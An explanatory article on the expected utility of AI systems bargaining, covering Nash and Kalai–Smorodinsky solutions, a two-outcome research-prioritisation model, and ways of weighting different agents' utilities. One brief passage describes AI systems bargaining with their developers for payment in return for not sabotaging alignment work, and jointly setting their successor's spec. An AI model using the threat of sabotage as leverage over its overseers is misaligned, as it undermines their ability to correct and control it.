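# Expected utility of outcomes when several AI systems bargain

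## What does it mean for AI systems to bargain?

Bargaining is the process by which parties with different aims decide how to divide something they all want or can only produce together. For example, employers and trade unions bargain over wages, and governments bargain over tariffs. AI systems can also bargain, whether they act for different people and firms or pursue their own goals. The result can be a deal that suits everyone or a fight that leaves every party worse off than before. The expected utility of bargaining is the average value of its possible results, good and bad, weighted by how likely each one is.

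Most of the ideas behind the expected utility of a bargaining outcome are older than AI. They come from decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, and game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

### Utility and expected utility

A utility is a number that represents how good a party considers an outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the outcome's probability.

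The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker who must decide whether to take an umbrella. The probability of rain is 0.6. Taking the umbrella means a dry but encumbered walk, with a utility of 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home has a utility of 0 if it rains and 10 if it does not. The two options compare as follows:

- Take the umbrella: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5
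- Leave it at home: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

So the walker should take the umbrella. This answer depends on how far apart the utilities are as well as on their order. Suppose that getting wet is only a nuisance, with a utility of 2, while carrying the umbrella has a utility of 4 and staying dry without it has 8. The walker still ranks the three outcomes in the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has a higher expected utility than taking it, 4.4 compared with 4.

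The choice of scale, however, does not affect the advice. Doubling every utility or adding 7 to each changes nothing, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit does not change the weather. So if each party's utilities record only its own preferences on an arbitrary scale, a utility of 10 for one party does not represent the same amount of anything as a utility of 10 for another.

Decision theorists today mostly treat utility as a measure of preference. An AI system has preferences in this minimal sense if its choices are consistent enough to be described by numerical utilities, whether or not it has feelings.

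### Dividing a stock of computing power

Suppose the owner of a data centre offers two AI systems 100 units of computing power if they agree on how to divide it. One system screens candidate drugs for a pharmaceutical company, and each extra unit lets it screen the same number of additional molecules. The other forecasts the weather for an electricity company, and its first units improve the forecasts much more than later ones do. If the two systems do not agree, the owner sells all 100 units to somebody else.

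Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, reduced such situations to a set of possible agreements and a disagreement point. Each agreement is written as a pair of utilities, one for each party, and the disagreement point is what each party gets if there is no agreement. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, points out that an agreement needs everyone's consent, whereas any one party can cause disagreement by refusing.

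Suppose the screening system's utility is its share of the stock, so that 50 units give it 0.5 and all 100 give it 1. Let the forecasting system's utility be the square root of its share, so that it reaches 0.5 with only 25 units and needs the other 75 to reach 1. Without an agreement, both have a utility of 0.

A settlement is an agreement that all parties accept instead of conflict or going their separate ways. Bargaining fails when the parties make incompatible demands and reach no settlement, for instance when one holds out for 50 units and the other for 70.

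An outcome is Pareto-efficient when no system can gain without another losing. If each system takes 40 units and 20 stand idle, the outcome is inefficient, because either system could take the idle units without the other losing anything. Tossing a coin for the whole stock is also inefficient, though less obviously. The toss gives each system an expected utility of 0.5. An even division gives the screening system the same 0.5 and the forecasting system about 0.71, because half the stock is worth more to the forecasting system than a 50% chance of the whole.

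However, efficiency alone does not determine how the parties should divide the 100 units. Every division that uses all of them is Pareto-efficient, including 99 to 1 and 1 to 99. Both systems do better under any division that gives each of them something than at the disagreement point, but their interests are directly opposed on which division to choose. Nash defined the bargaining problem as one in which the parties can collaborate for mutual benefit "in more than one way". *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) points out that, when designing AI agents, it is often not obvious what cooperating means, since there are many ways to share the gains from it.

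### Two rules for choosing a settlement

Choosing the division with the highest total utility is a poor rule unless there is some independent reason to trust the scales on which the utilities are measured. In the example, this rule gives the screening system 75 units and the forecasting system 25. Doubling all of the screening system's utilities doesn't change its preferences, but the rule then gives the forecasting system only 6.25 units.

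Nash's solution avoids this by multiplying instead of adding. It selects the agreement with the largest product of the parties' gains, where a party's gain is its utility from the agreement minus its utility at the disagreement point. Doubling one party's utility scale doubles the product for every agreement, so the same agreement still has the largest product.

If *x* is the screening system's share, the product to maximise is *x* × √(1 − *x*), which is largest at *x* = 2/3. The screening system then holds 66.7 units, so moving one unit changes its gain by about 1.5 per cent. The forecasting system holds 33.3 units, so one unit is 3 per cent of its holding, but the square root halves the effect on its gain to about 1.5 per cent. These changes offset each other, so no small transfer in either direction can raise the product.

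Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different rule: each party gets the same fraction of the most it could gain from any agreement the other would still accept, and that fraction is as large as the stock allows. Here each system could gain at most 1, so the rule requires *x* = √(1 − *x*). This gives *x* ≈ 0.618, so each system gets about 62 per cent of its maximum gain.

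| Division | Units for screening | Units for forecasting | Utilities | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 50 | 50 | 0.50 and 0.71 | 0.354 |
| Nash | 66.7 | 33.3 | 0.67 and 0.58 | 0.385 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 61.8 | 38.2 | 0.62 and 0.62 | 0.382 |

The pair of utility functions comes from Kıbrıs, who uses it to model a tariff negotiation between the European Union and a country that wants to join. Both rules give the forecasting system less than half because it has diminishing returns. In general, under either rule, a party does better when its opponent's returns diminish faster. If the rule relies on the utilities that the parties report, the forecasting system has an incentive to claim falsely that every unit is worth the same to it, because the Nash solution would then give it 50 units instead of 33.3.

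Nash argued for the product rule from four conditions that a reasonable solution should meet. It should be Pareto-efficient, treat the parties alike if their situations are alike, and not depend on the scales of their utilities. The choice should also stay the same if some agreements that the parties would not have chosen anyway become impossible. Nash proved that only the product rule meets all four conditions.

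The proof starts by rescaling the utilities so that the agreement with the largest product of gains gives each party a gain of 1. No possible agreement can then have gains that sum to more than 2, since some mixture of it with the first agreement would have a larger product. The set of possible agreements therefore fits inside a larger, symmetrical set whose edge is the line where gains sum to 2. In that larger set, only the point where each party gains 1 satisfies both efficiency and equal treatment, and the last condition implies that the same point must be chosen in the original set.

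Kalai and Smorodinsky reject that last condition. Suppose, in the same example, that the forecasting software cannot use more than 40 units. Both rules already gave it fewer than that. Under Nash's rule it still gets 33.3, because the limit only removes outcomes the rule would not have chosen. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, its best achievable gain falls from 1 to 0.63, so it gets about 23.4 units instead of 38.2. Whether that is fair depends on whether a party that could never have used much should count as giving up less. Kalai and Smorodinsky replace Nash's condition with the requirement that if new possibilities open up for one party and the other's best achievable gain stays the same, the first party should not end up worse off. The Nash solution can violate this requirement.

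Both solutions depend heavily on the disagreement point. Suppose the drug company already holds a contract for 30 of the 100 units, which its screening system keeps whether or not there is a deal. The screening system's share then rises from 66.7 units to 76.7 under the Nash solution, and from 61.8 to 73.3 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. A party can therefore gain by improving its own fallback or by making the other party's fallback worse. In his paper, Nash rules out the second possibility by assuming that neither party can affect the other's well-being without its consent. This is a large assumption for AI systems that could attack or sabotage one another, and the disagreement point may be far below what either had before they met.

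A bargaining "solution" also does not guarantee agreement. Kıbrıs distinguishes two uses of such rules, which are predicting what bargainers will do and advising an arbitrator. As a prediction, Nash's argument applies to highly rational parties with equal bargaining skill and full knowledge of each other's preferences. Real parties may lack any of these, and they may not even share a rule. If the screening system insists on its Nash share of 66.7 units and the forecasting system on its Kalai–Smorodinsky share of 38.2, their demands add up to 104.9 units and the owner sells the stock to somebody else, even though a theorem supports each demand. The rules could still help by giving the parties an outcome to converge on. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, suggests that the Nash solution could do this even for agents that cannot communicate, because its supporting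 conditions make it stand out from the alternatives.

### What AI systems might bargain over

AI systems could bargain over resources other than computing power. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) uses "bargaining" for any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources, including automated trading, lawsuits, diplomacy between national AI projects and negotiations over the settlement of space. In this model, two AI agents tell each other what they demand and what they will do if bargaining fails, such as leaving the resource alone or starting a conflict. Bargaining ends when their demands are compatible or when both have locked in incompatible demands.

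DiGiovanni's examples of what AI systems might bargain over include the allocation of computing power among stakeholders and the terms of legal settlements. Others concern relations between AI systems and the people who run them, such as payment for an AI system's labour or for its commitment not to sabotage alignment work (efforts to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). AI systems might also bargain over the document that sets out how a successor they train jointly should behave (its "model spec").

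The same description fits the last case, even though it looks unlike dividing a stock. The possible agreements are drafts of the document, and each draft has some utility for each existing system. The disagreement point is what happens if the systems cannot settle on a draft. Perhaps each would train its own successor, and the successors would continue the dispute. A draft is Pareto-efficient if no other draft would be better for one system without being worse for another. There may be a great many such drafts. The stakes could also be much higher than in the data centre case, since a powerful successor might eventually control most of what its makers had been competing for.

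DiGiovanni does not assume that the agents will arrive at the Nash solution or any other cooperative rule, or that they have accurate beliefs about each other's commitments. Capable systems may therefore fail to settle even when many settlements would leave both better off, so anyone judging their prospects has to give some weight to failure.

Estimating an expected utility for the whole situation helps people compare ways to improve the outcome when AI systems bargain. They could try to give an AI system better values, make it readier to settle with systems whose values differ from its own, or limit the damage if they don't settle. Money and researchers devoted to one of these are not available for the others, and the benefits differ in kind, since one change may improve an outcome while another makes disaster less likely. To compare the changes, one can estimate the situation's expected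 utility with and without each, weighting outcomes as in the umbrella example, and see which raises it most for the effort.

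## How does the two-outcome model produce one number?

Hjalmar Wijk and Tristan Cook built a small quantitative model for comparisons of this kind but did not publish it. *Comparing Alignment to other AGI interventions* (Soto, 2024) mostly replicates their work. Soto's post was published on 20 March 2024 and grew out of a 2023 summer fellowship at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between advanced AI systems.

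Soto asked whether making AI systems more cooperative could be a better use of the next hour of research than giving them values like ours. Cooperation work might help in two situations, so the model treats it as two options. One is to improve how AI systems bargain if they share our values, and the other is to improve how they bargain if they don't.

People had already debated whether technical work to reduce AI conflict is useful. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, argued that it matters only if two conditions hold. First, highly capable AI systems must sometimes fail to avoid costly conflict on their own. Second, either such conflict can still happen when AI systems do what their overseers want, or it can be reduced even when they don't. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni expected most disagreement to be about quantities,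 such as the likelihood and size of conflicts, rather than about whether the work could possibly help. With a numerical model, two people can at least see where their estimates differ.

Soto leaves open who the bargaining agents are. They could be AI systems on Earth, states that rely heavily on AI, systems built by civilisations on different planets, or agents in separate universes that never communicate but take each other's likely choices into account. The same formula applies in every case, with different estimates.

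### The formula and its three inputs

The best-case utility, U_B, is how good the future is, by the modeller's values, if bargaining goes as well as possible for agents with those values. The worst-case utility, U_¬B, is how good it is if bargaining goes as badly as possible for them (the sign ¬ means "not"). The baseline settlement rate, b, is a number from 0 to 1 for how successful bargaining will be if nobody does anything further to improve it. The total expected utility is then:

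U = b·U_B + (1 − b)·U_¬B

This is the umbrella calculation again, with two outcomes and b as the weight. Suppose the best case is worth 100, the worst case is worth −50, and b is 0.6. These numbers are only an illustration, not anybody's estimate. They give:

U = 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−50) = 60 − 20 = 40

The formula can also be written as U = U_¬B + b·(U_B − U_¬B), which starts from the worst case and moves a fraction b of the way towards the best. In the example, the gap between the two is 150, and 60 per cent of 150 is 90, so U rises from −50 to 40. Each additional percentage point of b adds 1.5 to U.

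We can use U to compare very different projects. Suppose one project would make AI systems more willing to settle, so that failure is less likely and b rises from 0.60 to 0.62. U would rise to 43. Another project would improve the systems' values, which would leave b unchanged but raise the best case to 104 and the worst case to −48. U would then be 43.2, so on these made-up figures the two projects are worth almost the same.

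### The break-even rate

If bargaining fails often enough, the expected utility is negative. To find the rate at which this happens, set U to zero and solve for b:

b·U_B + (1 − b)·U_¬B = 0

b·(U_B − U_¬B) = −U_¬B

b = −U_¬B / (U_B − U_¬B)

In the example, the break-even rate is 50/150, or one third. At b = 0.3, just below that rate, U is 30 − 35 = −5. A break-even rate exists only if the best case is above zero and the worst case is below zero, since otherwise U has the same sign whatever b is.

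The worst case has a large effect on this threshold. In the following table the best case stays at 100:

| Worst-case utility | U at b = 0.6 | Value of one percentage point of b | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 56 | 1.1 | 9% |
| −50 | 40 | 1.5 | 33% |
| −150 | 0 | 2.5 | 60% |
| −1,000 | −340 | 11 | 91% |

For someone who thinks failed bargaining could be ten times as bad as successful bargaining is good, expected utility is positive only if the settlement rate b is above 91 per cent. Each percentage point added to b also raises expected utility ten times as much for that person as for someone who puts the worst case at −10.

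Research on medical decisions has a formula of the same form for when a doctor should treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain, though few doctors use it. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) explain in *The threshold model revisited* that treatment is worthwhile if the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating somebody who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating somebody who doesn't. If B is 100 and H is 50, the threshold is again one third.

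The doctor's zero has a clear meaning because B and H both measure the difference between treating and not treating a patient. In the bargaining model, the modeller has to choose what zero stands for. Adding 50 to both utilities would not change any comparison between projects, but U would rise from 40 to 90 and no break-even rate above zero would remain. So the threshold of one third is meaningful only if zero is, for example if zero stands for a future that contains nothing the modeller considers good or bad. A percentage point of b is worth 1.5 wherever zero is set.

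Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same thing twice. With recurrent blood clots, a new clot both defines the disease and is the harm that treatment is meant to prevent, so a careless calculation counts it in both the probability and the utilities. A modeller could make the same mistake with the bargaining model by choosing a low b because they expect many conflicts, then lowering U_B for the same reason. U_B already assumes that bargaining goes as well as possible, so the frequency of conflict should affect only b.

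### Two ways to read b

Soto defines b as the expected success of bargaining, but says it could also be interpreted as the percentage of interactions that end in "minimally cooperative bargaining settlements". These are different quantities, although the formula uses b for both.

Suppose first that b is the probability that everything goes well. Then the future has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 100 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −50. The average, weighted by probability, is 40, although neither possible future is worth that amount.

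Now suppose that b is the share of interactions that end in a settlement. Out of every 100 disputes, 60 end in agreement and 40 in failure. If the disputes are equally important and their values add up, the future is certain to be worth 40, with no chance of either total disaster or complete success.

Expected utility theory ranks these two situations equally if the utilities already reflect the modeller's attitude to risk, but they require different evidence. Counting how often AI systems reach agreement helps estimate the share, but helps much less in estimating the chance that everything goes well. If ten disputes each have an independent 60 per cent chance of settlement, the chance that all ten settle is 0.6 per cent.

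The formula also assumes that utility rises linearly with b, so that going from 0 to 0.1 adds as much as going from 0.9 to 1. This follows from the definition of expected utility if b is a probability, but if b is a share of interactions, it is a further assumption about the world and could easily be false. For example, agents might settle their most important disputes first, so that the first quarter of settlements brings half of the total gain. U at b = 0.25 would then be 25, while the formula gives −12.5.

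A modeller can combine the two readings by treating b as the expected share. Suppose the share of disputes that settle is equally likely to be 90 per cent or 30 per cent. The expected share is 0.6, and the expected utility is again 40, halfway between the utilities at those two shares, 85 and −5. This shortcut works only if utility is a straight-line function of the share.

The number b may also be neither a probability nor a share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the Hurwicz criterion, a rule for people who have no information about which outcome to expect. They take an average of the best and worst outcomes, weighted by how optimistic they are. Somebody with an optimism of 0.6 would also arrive at 40. The arithmetic is the same, but evidence about AI systems could show that 0.6 is too high only if it is a probability rather than an attitude. A modeller who picks b without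 such evidence is probably closer to using the Hurwicz criterion than to estimating an expected utility.

### Outcomes between the best and the worst

If b is the share of interactions that end in at least a minimal settlement, the formula overvalues those settlements, because it gives every one the value of the best case. In the data centre example, the two AI systems could agree to take one unit of computing power each and leave the other 98 idle. This counts as a settlement because both are better off than without a deal, but it wastes nearly all the computing power they could have shared.

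Current AI agents do reach wasteful agreements. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, had pairs of AI agents negotiate job offers and supply contracts. Each negotiation covered five issues, and neither agent could see how much the other cared about each one. The researchers could calculate the value of every possible deal. The agents reached agreement in 96.2 per cent of 160 negotiations, but only 0.7 per cent of the agreements were Pareto-efficient.

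A deal fails the test of Pareto efficiency if it misses even a tiny improvement, but the average agreement gave up 20.5 per cent of the joint value available. A deal picked at random from those both sides would accept would have lost only slightly more, 24.1 per cent. Every negotiation also included one issue on which both agents wanted the same thing, and 76.6 per cent of the agreements failed to give it to them. Deception does not seem to be the main reason, because the losses were similar whether the researchers told the agents to be honest about their priorities or allowed them to mislead.

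Simulated markets show a similar pattern. In *From Chats to Markets*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as buyers and sellers of things like phones and apartment rentals. The price only moves money between the two sides. The joint gain depends on terms such as delivery speed or lease length, where a concession may matter little to one side and a lot to the other. The agents usually reached a deal but often missed such concessions, and the best model scored 42.3 out of 100 on a measure that rewards deals with high joint value. Stronger models have appeared since and may do better.

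People make this mistake too. *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making* (Thompson and Hrebec, 1996) reviewed 32 experiments in which negotiators settled on terms that didn't take advantage of their shared interests.

The effect on U can be considerable. Suppose a modeller takes the agreement rate of 0.962 from Li and colleagues' experiment as b and keeps the utilities of 100 and −50. U is then 94.3. If each settlement is really worth 79.5 instead of 100, in line with the joint value the agents lost, U is only 74.6. (This is a rough illustration, since joint value for two negotiators need not match what a modeller cares about.)

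The formula errs in the other direction for failures, because it gives every failure the value of the worst case. In DiGiovanni's bargaining model, agents that fail to agree may walk away. Suppose 60 per cent of interactions end in a settlement worth 100, 30 per cent end with the parties walking away at a value of 0, and 10 per cent end in conflict at −50. The expected utility is 55, but the formula gives 40 because it values all the failures at −50. There is no reason to think the two errors cancel out.

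Decision theory offers a way to fix this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of someone choosing a holiday who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If this person is indifferent between a trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok is three quarters of the way up the scale from worst to best. Similarly, a settlement worth 70 is 80 per cent of the way from −50 to 100, so it is as good as an 80 per cent chance of the best case and a 20 per cent chance of the worst.

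So b could be the average position of all the possible outcomes on this scale. The formula then gives the right expected utility however many outcomes there are. For the wasteful agreements above, b would be 0.83 rather than 0.96, and for the case in which some parties walk away, it would be 0.7 rather than 0.6. But the modeller can't find this b by counting agreements. They first have to judge how good each kind of settlement and each kind of failure is, which is much of the work that the simple formula seemed to make unnecessary.

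### How the model treats values and cooperation

The full model has ten more variables. Three describe the population of agents, and seven describe a single agent and the efforts to influence it. All ten affect U only by changing b, U_B or U_¬B.

Every agent in the model either has approximately the modeller's values (V) or has other values (¬V), and is either cooperative (C) or not (¬C). An agent that shares most but not all of the modeller's values must still be classed as V or ¬V. Soto deliberately leaves V and C vague. Modellers may define them as they like, as long as they use the same definitions when they estimate the best and worst cases.

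In the model, cooperation matters only for its effects. A higher proportion of cooperative agents can raise b, but it can't change U_B or U_¬B. A change in how many agents share the modeller's values, however, can alter all three inputs.

The assumption that cooperation work affects only b fits poorly with part of Soto's description of that work, which includes reducing the harm from conflict. Suppose new safeguards make failed bargaining less destructive, raising its value from −50 to −30. The natural way to record this is to change U_¬B, which raises U from 40 to 48. Under the assumption, we would instead have to record it as a rise in b from 0.6 to about 0.65. That makes sense if b is an average position on the scale from worst to best, but not if b is the share of disputes that end in a settlement, because the safeguards haven't settled any more disputes.

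A single b also has to cover bargaining with agents whose values are similar and agents whose values are very different. If a quarter of interactions are with similar agents and 90 per cent of these succeed, while half of the rest succeed, the overall rate is 0.6. This average doesn't show which agents the failures involve, and it changes if the mix of agents changes. Soto calls the single variable "clunky" for this reason and reports improving on it in later versions.

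### How well grounded the inputs are

Soto also says that estimating U_B, U_¬B and b is the part of the model that "feels most ungrounded". The worst case depends heavily on how often one expects agents to retaliate against or punish each other. The best case depends on which other agents there are and on the modeller's ethics, including how much the modeller cares whether agents with different aims succeed. In a follow-up post a day later, Soto mentions more complex versions that represent trade, conflict, escalation and agents running out of resources, but does not give details.

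Even moderate uncertainty about the inputs can make it unclear whether U is positive or negative. Suppose the best case is 100, but the modeller knows only that the worst case is between −10 and −150 and that b is between 0.4 and 0.8. U could then be anything from −50 to 78. Raising b by one percentage point always increases U, and the size of the increase varies much less, from 1.1 to 2.5. The model is therefore more useful for valuing an improvement in bargaining than for judging whether the future will be good. Comparing projects still requires an estimate of how many percentage points each would add to b.

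## Whose utility is the total?

In the two-outcome model, U reflects only the modeller's values, so the success of an agent with other values counts only as much as the modeller cares about it. Suppose the modeller is the pharmaceutical company whose system screens drugs. A settlement that gives the forecasting system 99 of the 100 units is then nearly worthless to the company, even though it is Pareto-efficient.

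"Total utility" can also mean the sum of what all the bargaining agents get, each measured by its own values. An arbitrator or people building one AI system to serve several owners might want this number. It can rank settlements differently from the modeller's total, which requires only one set of preferences. Summing over agents also requires a way to compare one agent's gains with another's losses.

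### Adding up different agents' utilities

Suppose agents A and B can reach three outcomes. X gives them utilities of 10 and 0, Y gives them 0 and 1, and Z gives them 5 and 0.7. The sums are 10, 1 and 5.7, so X looks best. Now multiply B's utilities by 100, which changes none of B's preferences. The sums become 10, 100 and 75, and Y looks best.

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020) give an everyday example of the same problem in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*: we cannot tell from utility functions alone whether Alice's preference for coffee over tea is twice as strong as Bob's for beer over vodka. The economist Kenneth Arrow thought that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*), but the economist Amartya Sen argued that a planner ranking outcomes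 for a whole society may have to compare people's welfare.

Let *k* be the number of units of A's utility that one unit of B's is worth. The total is then 10 for X, *k* for Y and 5 + 0.7*k* for Z. X has the highest total if *k* is below about 7.1, Z if *k* is between about 7.1 and 16.7, and Y if *k* is higher. In the first sum *k* was 1, and in the second it was 100. A modeller who cares about both agents also needs a *k*, but can get it from their own values by asking how much of A's success they would give up for B's.

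### Harsanyi's weighted sum

Why add utilities at all, rather than combine them in some other way? The best-known argument comes from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*. It rests on three assumptions:

- Each party's preferences between lotteries follow expected utility theory.
- The overall ranking, which compares lotteries on behalf of the whole group, follows it too.
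- If every party finds one lottery at least as good as another, the overall ranking agrees. If one of them also finds it better, it is better overall.

Harsanyi proved that the overall ranking must then be a weighted sum of the parties' utilities.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, show why with an example. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. In one coin toss, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives each of them a coconut. In another, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Both tosses give Ann a half chance of an apple and Bob a half chance of a strawberry, so each is indifferent between the tosses. By the third assumption, the tosses are equally good overall. If the outcome where both get coconuts has value zero, then the value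 of both getting their preferred fruit must equal the value when only Ann gets her fruit plus the value when only Bob gets his.

The weights come from a similar step. Suppose Ann likes bananas best and finds an apple as good as a 60 per cent chance of a banana. If Bob gets a coconut either way, Ann's apple must be worth 60 per cent as much overall as her banana. Her weight is the overall value of moving her from a coconut to a banana while Bob keeps a coconut. The theorem doesn't fix that value, so it leaves *k* open. Harsanyi thought that anyone who accepts the assumptions must at least act as if they could compare people's utilities, even where the facts don't settle the comparison.

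Some people reject the second assumption because of fairness. Suppose one outcome gives two parties utilities of 1 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 1. Tossing a coin to choose between the outcomes gives each party an expected utility of 0.5, and many people would consider this better than either outcome. But in expected utility theory, a coin toss between two outcomes can't be better than both. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, use this case to prove that neither the Nash solution nor the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can come from an overall ranking that follows expected utility theory.

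Sen's objection is that the sum of utilities may not measure total well-being. Suppose utility is the square root of well-being. Two people with five units of well-being each then have a total utility of about 4.5, while one person with ten units and another with none have about 3.2, even though total well-being is the same in both cases. So, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept, Harsanyi's theorem supports maximising total well-being only if utility rises in a straight line with well-being. The utilities of AI systems may only describe their choices, so whether these systems have any well-being to add is a further question.

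### Why cooperating agents need the same weights

Any efficient division of the data centre's computing power maximises a weighted sum of the two systems' utilities for some choice of weights. With equal weights, the screening system gets 75 units. Counting the forecasting system's utility 1.15 times as much gives the Nash division, and counting it 1.41 times as much gives the even split. So the two systems could bargain over weights instead of units.

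But the agents have to settle on the same weights. Treutlein proves this for agents that each control their own resources, including agents too far apart to communicate. In one of his examples, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5, and each can spend them on Alice's aims or Bob's. Alice gains a utility of 1 from each unit spent on her aims. If either of them spends *y* units on Bob's aims, Bob gains √(2*y*), so the returns diminish.

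Suppose Alice counts both utilities equally while Bob counts his own three times as much as Alice's. Alice then spends 0.5 units on Bob's aims, and Bob spends 4.5. This gives Alice a utility of 10 and Bob a utility of 4. If each had spent 2.5 units on Bob's aims instead, Alice would still have 10 and Bob would have about 4.5. The first split wastes resources because the last unit Alice spends on Bob's aims achieves three times as much as the last unit Bob spends on them. This difference disappears if Alice and Bob use the same weights.

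The proof requires each agent's utility to be a sum of separate contributions from each party. It also requires smooth trade-offs, because at a sharp corner in the set of possible outcomes, slightly different weights can lead to the same choice. Two generous agents could still waste much of what they could have gained if each makes up its own weights.

### What happens if the agents' beliefs differ

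Two AI systems that jointly design a successor might agree on weights for their utilities and build them in permanently. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) shows that this can be a mistake if the two systems disagree about the facts.

In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. A whole cake is worth 30 to each of them, half is worth 20, and none is worth 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will look green. They could tell the robot to give Alice the whole cake if it looks red and Bob the whole cake if it looks green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from splitting it equally.

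A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum can't follow that policy. If Alice's share of the weight is below one third, it gives Bob the whole cake whatever the colour. Between one third and two thirds, it cuts the cake in half, and above two thirds it gives Alice everything. Critch proves that every fixed weighting, including the borderline ones, gives Alice, Bob or both an expected utility below 27.

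Under a Pareto-efficient policy, the robot must estimate each party's utility using that party's own beliefs, and shift weight over time towards whoever predicted its observations better. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and Alice gave a 0.9 probability to the cake being red while Bob gave 0.1. If the robot sees a red cake, it multiplies each party's weight by that party's probability, so Alice gets the cake. When the parties share the same beliefs, both weights change by the same factor, and Harsanyi's sum of utilities with fixed weights is enough.

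Whatever colour the cake turns out to be, the bet produces utilities of 30 and 0, while sharing produces 20 and 20. A modeller who values both owners equally would therefore prefer sharing, although both owners prefer the bet. If Alice is right about the sensors, Bob's expected utility from the bet is 3, not 27. Peitler and Schlag cite a general proof by the economist Philippe Mongin that, when beliefs differ, an overall ranking cannot always both follow expected utility theory and match the preferences everyone shares.

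Critch's result also leaves the starting weights to be negotiated, and a policy that ignores Bob completely is still Pareto-efficient. It assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and have already taken them into account. In practice, they might exaggerate how good their alternatives are to get more weight.

### Scaling each agent from worst to best

One common way to choose the weights is to rescale each agent's utilities so that its worst outcome is 0 and its best is 1, then add them. Multiplying B's utilities by 100 no longer changes the totals, because B's range grows by the same factor. In the example, Z now has the highest total under either choice of units.

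Now suppose there is a fourth possible outcome, T, worth −90 to A and 0 to B. Nobody would propose T, since every other outcome is better for A and at least as good for B. But A's range grows from 10 to 100, so the gap between X and Y shrinks from 1 to 0.1 on A's scale. B's scale stays the same, and Y wins.

| Outcome (A, B) | Raw sum | B's units × 100 | Scaled sum | Scaled sum with T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
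| X (10, 0) | **10** | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Y (0, 1) | 1 | **100** | 1 | **1.9** |
| Z (5, 0.7) | 5.7 | 75 | **1.2** | 1.65 |
| T (−90, 0) | – | – | – | 0 |

Adding T raises the *k* implied by scaling from 10 to 100, which is the same as multiplying B's utilities by 100 and adding them to A's without scaling. A less extreme T would also change the recommended settlement from Z to Y, as long as it is worse than about −6.7 for A. T's probability makes no difference, so even a very unlikely worst case can decide the result. In the two-outcome model, by contrast, a modeller who shares A's values and gives T a one-in-a-million chance would barely change U. Arrow noticed in 1951 that scaled sums are sensitive to outcomes that are worse for everyone, as *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) notes.

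This sensitivity may not always be a fault. Peitler and Schlag retell a case in which four of five children prefer one option because it gives each of them 1,001 toys instead of 1,000. The fifth child dies under that option and is cured under the other. To see how little the four would lose under the other option, we have to compare one toy with something much worse, such as their own deaths, even though no available option would kill them. Likewise, comparing X, Y and Z with T may show that A has little at stake in the choice among those three.

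The comparison is only fair if the list of disasters is equally complete for both agents. If we add another outcome, worth 0 to A and −9 to B, then B's range grows from 1 to 10, *k* falls back to 10, and Z again has the higher total, 1.92 to 1.9. A modeller who thinks harder about what could go wrong for A than for B will therefore favour B without meaning to.

Supporters of scaling can still point out that it needs no information beyond the agents' preferences and stops an agent from gaining influence just by using bigger numbers. Aziz (2019) adds in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* that most ways of combining utilities make sense only on a common scale. Peitler and Schlag derive the scaled sum from conditions that include treating the parties alike and respecting preferences they all share. Karni and Weymark (2024) derive equal weights from a different set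 of conditions.

MacAskill and colleagues object that the rule uses only the two ends of each scale. They discuss moral theories, but the same problem arises for agents. Someone might be 99 per cent confident in a form of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and 1 per cent confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. After scaling, a lie is as bad under the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are under the first. The rule therefore forbids this person to lie to a murderer, even to save their family. An AI agent that rated every outcome as either perfect or unacceptable would gain influence in the same way.

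Sen observed that other rules are just as symmetrical, such as setting the worst outcome to 0 and making each agent's utilities add up to 1. MacAskill and colleagues prefer to give every utility function the same variance, a measure of how widely its values spread around their average. Under both rules, the choice is Z before T is added and Y afterwards, if all outcomes count equally. But variance can also be calculated by weighting outcomes by their probability. If X, Y and Z are equally likely, adding T then changes the choice only when T's probability is above about 0.4 per cent.

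Armstrong points out in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that agents may also have a reason to lie about their utilities under all these rules. If A reports that T is worth −5 instead of −90, the scaled sum chooses Z, which A prefers to Y.

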